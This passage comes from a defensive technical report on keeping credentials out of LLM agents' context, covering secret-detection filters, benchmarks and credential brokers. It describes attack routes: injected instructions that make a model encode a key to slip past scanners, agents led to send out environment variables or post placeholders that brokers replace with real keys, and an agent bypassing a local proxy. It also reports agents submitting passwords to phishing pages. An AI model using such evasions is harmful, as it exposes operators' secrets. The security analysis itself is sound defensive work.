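Exact matching works poorly for very short secrets. If the shop adds its refund code, `4821`, to the filter, the filter will also remove those digits from every order number and price that contains them. Exact matching also can't find a secret that nobody has listed, such as a token that Google issues during a login or one that a customer pastes into a support ticket.

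### Asking the issuer

A scanner can also test a suspected key by trying to log in to the service that issued it. TruffleHog does this for the key types it supports, and a successful login is strong evidence that the key is real. This helps with cleaning up old code, where an owner may have thousands of alerts and wants to start with the keys that still work.

Checking a suspected key with its issuer is less well suited to a live filter. The check takes time, needs an internet connection and sends the key to another company. A key that fails the check may still be real, because the issuer could be down or the key might work only from certain addresses. A filter that let every unconfirmed key through would depend on the issuer always being available.

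The table shows how the other methods handle different kinds of text when the shop has listed its connection string and password separately and the entropy limit is 4 bits.

| Text in the output | Prefix | Connection string pattern | Entropy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GitHub access token | Found | Missed | Found | Missed unless listed |
| The shop's whole connection string | Missed | Found | Depends on how the filter splits it | Found |
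| `maple-7731` by itself | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A random 32-character key | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed unless listed |
| A harmless file checksum in mixed upper- and lower-case letters and digits | Ignored | Ignored | False alarm | Ignored |

A good filter combines several methods, but each one it adds brings its own false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

Secrets are rare in tool output, so even an accurate filter may flag more harmless outputs than secrets. Suppose agents receive 10,000 tool outputs, 20 of which contain a secret. A filter that catches 90% of secrets and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would flag 18 outputs that contain a secret and about 100 that don't.

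| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a secret | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | About 100 | About 9,880 | 9,980 |

Only 18 of the 118 alarms, about 15%, are for real secrets. Catching the other two secrets would barely change this, because most alarms come from the many harmless outputs. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more. There would then be about ten false alarms, and 64% of all alarms would be for real secrets.

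False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each harmless result has a 1% chance of setting off the filter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If the filter stopped the task each time, users would soon get annoyed and turn it off, as happened with Docker's gateway. A filter that replaces only the suspicious characters does less damage, since the agent can often continue without the replaced text, such as a file's checksum.

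The 1% figure is invented, and real filters vary. *Argus* (2025), a paper on using several cooperating agents to find leaked secrets, criticizes ordinary pattern and entropy scanners for producing many false positives. Mishra's scanner raised only ten alarms in 292,527 lines of real code, a rate far below 1%, but all ten were false.

A language model may detect secrets better than fixed rules because it can take the surrounding text into account. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested ten detectors on 194 credentials from web application code. Claude Opus found 166, SecretSifter, a dedicated scanner, found 151, and the other eight found fewer. The comparison may have favored Claude, because a model compiled the answer list, apart from 27 credentials that people added by hand. Sending the text to a hosted model would defeat the purpose if the aim is to keep secrets from model providers.

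### Encoded, split and embedded secrets

Programs change the form of a secret for ordinary reasons. Many web services accept a username and password that the client has combined and encoded as Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. If a debugging log includes that request, it contains the password in a form that no rule for connection strings will match. According to GitHub's documentation for the version that companies run themselves, its log filter also looks for common encodings such as Base64. The filter can't cover every possible change, and GitHub states that the redaction is "not guaranteed".

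A secret can also end up in pieces. A terminal may wrap a long key onto a second line, or a program may print a username, password and server in separate columns. A filter that removes only one piece can leave enough of the rest to be useful. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to protect private text in requests to models, therefore counts a partial leak whenever four or more consecutive characters remain, so the `7731` left over from `maple@7731` would count.

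Shell commands can also expose secrets. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an example from an agent's own session logs. The agent had run `ps`, which lists running programs, to check on an experiment. The output included the full command that had started the experiment, and that command contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a fallback value, in the form `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<raw-key>}`. A scanner that looks for `api_key=` followed by a value would miss it. The agent hadn't asked for a key and had no reason to expect one in a list of programs.

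Gitleaks and TruffleHog both missed the secrets in about a fifth of the affected Claude Code approval files that Apiiro found. These files consist largely of shell commands, which often identify a password only by its position or a single letter. For example, MySQL's command-line program accepts a password directly after `-p`, but a general scanner can't treat every `-p` as a sign of a password.

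The choice of rules matters as much as the method. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records what agents do for later replay. The system uses rules from gitleaks to remove secrets before saving the record, then scans the result again. According to its documentation, the rules don't cover passwords, connection strings, bearer tokens, private keys in a common file format or several cloud companies' keys. The second scan will miss these too if it uses the same rules. This filter would therefore miss the one secret that matters for the shop.

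### Tests on agents' output

Researchers have tested scanners mostly on source code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), the SkillsMP study, says that existing detectors don't cover secrets that a program prints into a model's context. That is fair for the academic work it reviews, but Docker's gateway was already scanning tool output by then.

In one of the few direct measurements, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic agent sessions and compared their own filter, SlotGuard, with one that replaces secrets with typed labels such as "API key". The labeling filter leaked 23.5% of the credentials, mostly because it missed split and embedded values, and it leaked at least one in every session. SlotGuard leaked none. It records each secret it sees in a session, which lets it recognize fragments and variants later.

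The 23.5% is about 200 credentials, the same as the number of sessions. The researchers may have planted one especially hard credential in each session, in which case the figure reflects the test's design more than what a filter would miss in real use. They built both the test and the winning filter.

The results on whether agents could still do their work are more striking. The table gives the share of 200 tasks each model completed.

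| Model | No filter | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

SlotGuard did well because it replaces each value with an invented one of the same form. The model would see the shop's connection string with a different password and could still recognize it as a valid PostgreSQL database address. If a generic label replaced the password, the model might treat the password as missing or write a command with broken syntax.

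These filters also hid file paths, email addresses and server names. An agent can't edit a file if it doesn't know where the file is, so much of the collapse probably came from the missing paths. A filter that removed only passwords and keys would presumably do far less damage.

*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026), a study of agents working with health records, found a similar but milder drawback. Agents with no defense exposed protected values in 78.5% of trials. Simple masking reduced the exposure, but the agents then succeeded in their actions only 45% to 59% of the time. A version that could restore the real values raised this to between 87.5% and 92%. Agents need patients' details to look up records, whereas the shop's agent can count orders without seeing a password.

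### Accidents and attackers

The case for filtering is strongest when secrets leak by accident. SlotGuard's fixed rules take a median of about 14 millionths of a second per turn, a negligible delay. Its optional language model, which runs on the user's computer and looks for sensitive names that the rules miss, takes about three-quarters of a second. A shop that used exact matching for its own passwords and patterns for everyone else's would have blocked the error message that started its problems, with few false alarms.

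An attacker can use planted instructions to get the model to disguise a secret before the filter reads it. Microsoft's test prompt for Claude Code had the model alter a key before printing it, and GitHub's scanner missed the credentials that Copilot had encoded. Better rules would catch some of these attempts, but the attacker can see that one has failed and try something else.

Filters on tool output can't catch a secret that never appears there. For example, an agent's command can contain only the variable name `$DATABASE_URL` and still send its value over the network. The surest way to prevent this is to keep the password out of any environment where the agent's commands run.

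## Letting an agent use a key it never sees

A credential broker is a trusted component that adds a secret to an outgoing request, so an agent can use a service without holding the key. Setting one up takes some work, but a benchmark from October 2026 suggests that models can't be relied on to guard the secrets they hold.

### Seven models and a login page

Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, gave agents passwords and personal details for 15 invented services and recorded where the agents entered them. In 512 directed scenarios, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In 256 autonomous scenarios, the agent sorted an inbox and nobody asked it to log in anywhere. Half of each set was phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted service to collect passwords, and the other half was legitimate. The researchers scored what each agent actually submitted,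 not what it said it had done. These are the results for the five commercial models:

| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: legitimate tasks not completed | Autonomous: leaked | Autonomous: legitimate tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
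| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |

Two smaller open-weight models did worse, leaking in 66.5% and 76.7% of directed phishing runs.

Opus 4.8 leaked far less when sorting email, but largely because it seldom logged in to anything. The 88.3% figure somewhat overstates the failures, because the benchmark counts any legitimate run without a submitted form as a failure, and an agent told only to sort email has a fair reason not to log in to a bank on its own. In a related set of 768 phishing emails about genuine tasks, Opus flagged the request in 722 cases and ignored the other 46.

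The user's wording also made a large difference. In the directed scenarios, Opus leaked in 44.3% of phishing runs when the request was neutral and in 10.9% when the request asked it to check the address first.

Most models leaked passwords most often on pages with the right address but no encryption, where someone on the same network could read the password. In directed cases, Opus submitted a password 90.6% of the time on these pages, compared with 9.4% when the address was misspelled. Telling Opus to compare each page's address with the official one cut its leak rate from 46.9% to 12.0%. Unencrypted pages made up 12.5% of phishing cases, so they probably account for nearly all the remaining leaks.

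CredLeakBench tests phishing for credentials that the agent was given, not secrets that turn up in tool output. It also leaves out newer models such as Opus 5.5. But the models it tested often failed to check that an address matched an approved one and used encryption, which ordinary software can do reliably. A broker does this check every time, whatever the user or an attacker has written.

### One request through a broker

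Suppose the shop wants its agent to list yesterday's refunds at its payment company. With a broker, the process could look like this:

1. The developer stores the payments key in the broker and ties it to one destination, `https://api.payments.example`.
2. The agent names the connection, `payments`, and asks for yesterday's refunds.
3. The broker checks that the request is going to the approved destination.
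4. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The broker returns the payment company's response, and the application adds it to the context.

The payments key is never in the context or in the environment where the agent's commands run. Text planted by an attacker could still make the agent send every environment variable to another server, but the key would not be among them.

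Many command-line programs won't start without a key in an environment variable, so some brokers set that variable to a placeholder. The program sends the placeholder as its key, and the broker replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. A thief who copies the placeholder can't use it to log in from another computer.

A broker can also hold the model's API key, which was hard to keep away from the agents in build jobs. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files and settings files that any user could read. In the new design, a small helper program running beside each agent adds the Anthropic API key to the agent's model requests and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the helper, so the helper limits their number, size and destination.

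The shop's `query_orders` server already did part of a broker's job by logging in to the database for the model. The password leaked because the server included it in its reply.

### Vault tools that return the value

Companies often store credentials in a secrets manager, a program such as HashiCorp's Vault that keeps them encrypted and controls who can fetch them. It protects a key in storage, but not from a model that has a tool for fetching the key.

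HashiCorp makes an MCP server for Vault. HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists a `read_secret` tool, which returns "The secret value". If the shop's agent used it to get the payments key, the key would go into the context just as it would with `get-env`. The model presumably has to supply the value when it stores a new secret with `create_secret`, so that secret would be in the context too.

HashiCorp's *Vault MCP server* warns that the server may expose Vault secrets to the connected application and model, and advises users against connecting untrusted applications or models. The server is in beta, and HashiCorp strongly discourages using beta features in production. Trusting the model isn't enough, because a trusted model can still follow instructions in a customer's complaint. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists prompt injection as a threat but excludes the underlying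 model's "inherent vulnerabilities", so the operator has to deal with a model that is easy to fool.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer vaults for their hosted agents, but these work with a broker, so the word "vault" doesn't show which design a product uses. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, secret values are write-only, so no later request to the vault returns them. OpenAI says the same of its vaults. Adobe's *Protecting secrets* recommends that developers add credentials on the server or in the connection itself, and never pass them as inputs that a model can see. This advice would rule out a tool like `read_secret`.

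### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. Code written by the agent receives a list of connection names. When a request goes to a connection's host, the vault adds the matching key.

The researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, each with a single connection. One connection was for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other was for GitHub. Before running each probe, the researchers wrote down the result they expected from a secure system. All 16 probes gave the expected result:

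| What the probes checked | Probes |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the key only for its own host | 5 |
| Unrelated services don't receive the key | 2 |
| The code making the request can't see the key | 2 |
| Environment variables don't contain the key | 2 |
| Common credential files and folders don't contain the key | 2 |
| The sandbox can't obtain a cloud login | 2 |
| A permitted request works | 1 |

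A sandbox with no internet connection would also leak nothing, so the design needed a control to show that the key was in use. For GitHub, the code requested the identity of the logged-in account without supplying a key. GitHub returned the identity, so the vault must have added the key.

The researchers ran other controls to check that the key went nowhere else. The code called echo services, which return the request they receive, and the replies did not contain the key. It also called OpenAI's API, which returned an error because the request had no credentials. Inside the sandbox, the researchers found 20 environment variables, none of which appeared to contain a secret. None of the 12 credential paths they tried existed.

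The FRED connection didn't work. FRED reads the key from the web address, as a setting called `api_key`, but the connection was set up to send it in a header, one of the labeled lines that accompany a web request. FRED replied that `api_key` was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. That is reasonable, but it explains how a test could score 16 out of 16 when one of its two connections was broken. FRED's reply doesn't show that the vault sent a key at all, so the GitHub experiment is better evidence that the vault can use a key without leaking it.

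Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often the vault would fail. Even if they had been a random sample of everything an agent might do, 16 passes would be compatible with quite a high failure rate. The highest rate p that would still produce 16 straight passes 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 17%

The researchers chose the probes by hand, so even that limit doesn't apply. The set of probes was also fixed, with no attacker adapting to the results. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which a website sends a request on to another address, or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. Their search for leaked keys relied on known formats, so it could have missed a key in an unusual format. They recommend running an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault, which would be a much harder test.

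### What a broker doesn't prevent

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| The key goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
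| The agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Somebody sets up a connection incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgments about their own company's product, not measurements, so a fall from 20 to 15 doesn't mean a quarter of the danger has gone. The first row also applies only if people use the vault, which can't stop somebody from pasting a key into a chat.

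The order of the scores is more believable than their size. The vault helps least when a connection has too many permissions, because it doesn't change what the service lets the key do. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent would not have found it in a file. But if Crane had then given the agent a connection that used this token to manage domains, the broker would have added the token to the deletion request as well, so a token kept in a broker still needs narrow scopes.

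Some brokers can also refuse particular requests. Vercel, a web hosting company, makes a sandbox for running agents' code, and the shop could give its firewall these rules:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.payments.example": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "startsWith": "/refunds" },
          "method": ["GET"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer pay_6c41f09be2" } }
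        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule adds the key to requests that read refunds. A request to issue a refund normally uses a different method, `POST`, so the last rule rejects it. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, if the operator leaves out the last rule, other requests still reach the payment company, but without the key.

Rules like these can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones at every service. Vercel's rules can match a request's address, method and headers but not its body, and some services accept every operation at one address and read the operation's name from the body. Planted text could also lead an agent to misuse an operation it needs, for example by posting a customer's details in a GitHub comment.

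### Secrets in the response

OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide to a tool that runs commands for a model, describes a broker feature called domain secrets. The model receives a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate component adds the real value only for approved domains. OpenAI states that raw values don't appear in the model's context. However, an approved service can itself send a secret back.

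OpenAI's own example casts doubt on that promise. It sends a made-up key to httpbin.org, an approved echo service, and asks the model to report what it sees. The service returns the headers it received, so the response will contain the key unless something removes it, and the guide doesn't describe any such filter. In OpenAI's November 2026 version of the guide, one code sample asks only for a status code and tells the model never to print headers or secret values, but others still ask for the headers. If a response does contain the key, the model has already read it by the time it follows the instruction not to print it.

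A broker has the keys it adds, so it can search each response for exact copies. fnox, an open-source broker, replaces a real secret if it appears in a response. Varlock, another broker that runs on the developer's computer, does this only for some responses, and its documentation warns users not to treat it as a firm barrier.

Redaction by exact matching misses any new secret that the service issues. With Anthropic's broker, for example, a program can use a stored secret to request a session token, which arrives in the sandbox unredacted. Anthropic recommends that operators make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token. Similarly, an agent with a brokered connection to a database host's API may be able to request a connection string and receive the password in the reply.

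### Three brokers compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Vercel each document a broker for agents that run in their own sandboxes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox holds | A placeholder | A placeholder | Nothing |
| Where the broker adds the key | Headers and body, unless the operator picks one | Authorization headers | Headers |
| Limits on where the key can go | A list of hosts, which the operator can leave unrestricted | One domain for each secret | A domain, and optionally certain addresses and methods |

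Anthropic's default of replacing placeholders in the request body is risky because an attacker could get the agent to post its placeholder as a comment on an approved site. The broker would replace the placeholder with the real key, and the site would publish it. Anthropic describes the body as the broader exposure surface and recommends limiting the hosts. Most services read keys from a header, so operators can usually turn off body replacement without breaking anything.

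Placeholders also break some programs. A program that checks a key's format may reject the placeholder at startup. Amazon's cloud services require a signature that the program calculates from the key, so one calculated from a placeholder is invalid. Anthropic's vaults are still in beta and hold at most 20 credentials each.

Vercel avoids placeholders, but its firewall has to decrypt a request to add the key, using a certificate made for that sandbox. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates therefore need extra setup. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that the firewall runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't turn it off. All of Vercel's plans include the firewall. But a new sandbox has unrestricted internet access until the operator sets a policy, whereas OpenAI's hosted containers have no internet access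 by default.

OpenAI's broker doesn't cover every key an agent might use. Its vaults work only for connections made from OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI, if an MCP server runs inside the agent's environment, its credentials go there too, and the agent's code can read them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that one of OpenAI's own keys also stays readable there, though that key can only connect environments.

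An agent may also be able to bypass a broker that runs on the developer's own computer. Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent, so an agent trying to get the secrets could start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and fetch them from where they are stored. Varlock recommends adding a sandbox to prevent this.

Any broker also gathers many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for applications on its site, and advised the affected users to replace them. The incident doesn't show that the attackers took or used every secret, but a company that adopts a hosted broker has to be ready to replace all its keys at once.

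None of this solves the shop's original problem, because its secret is a PostgreSQL password. Vercel's firewall can allow a PostgreSQL connection but can't add a password to it, and Anthropic's broker works on the headers and bodies of web requests. The shop would need a server outside the sandbox to run the queries. HashiCorp describes a design like this, in which the agent calls an MCP server, which gets a short-lived credential from Vault and uses it without passing it to the model. If that server's error messages quoted the connection string, the model would still read the password, though the password might expire before anyone could use it.
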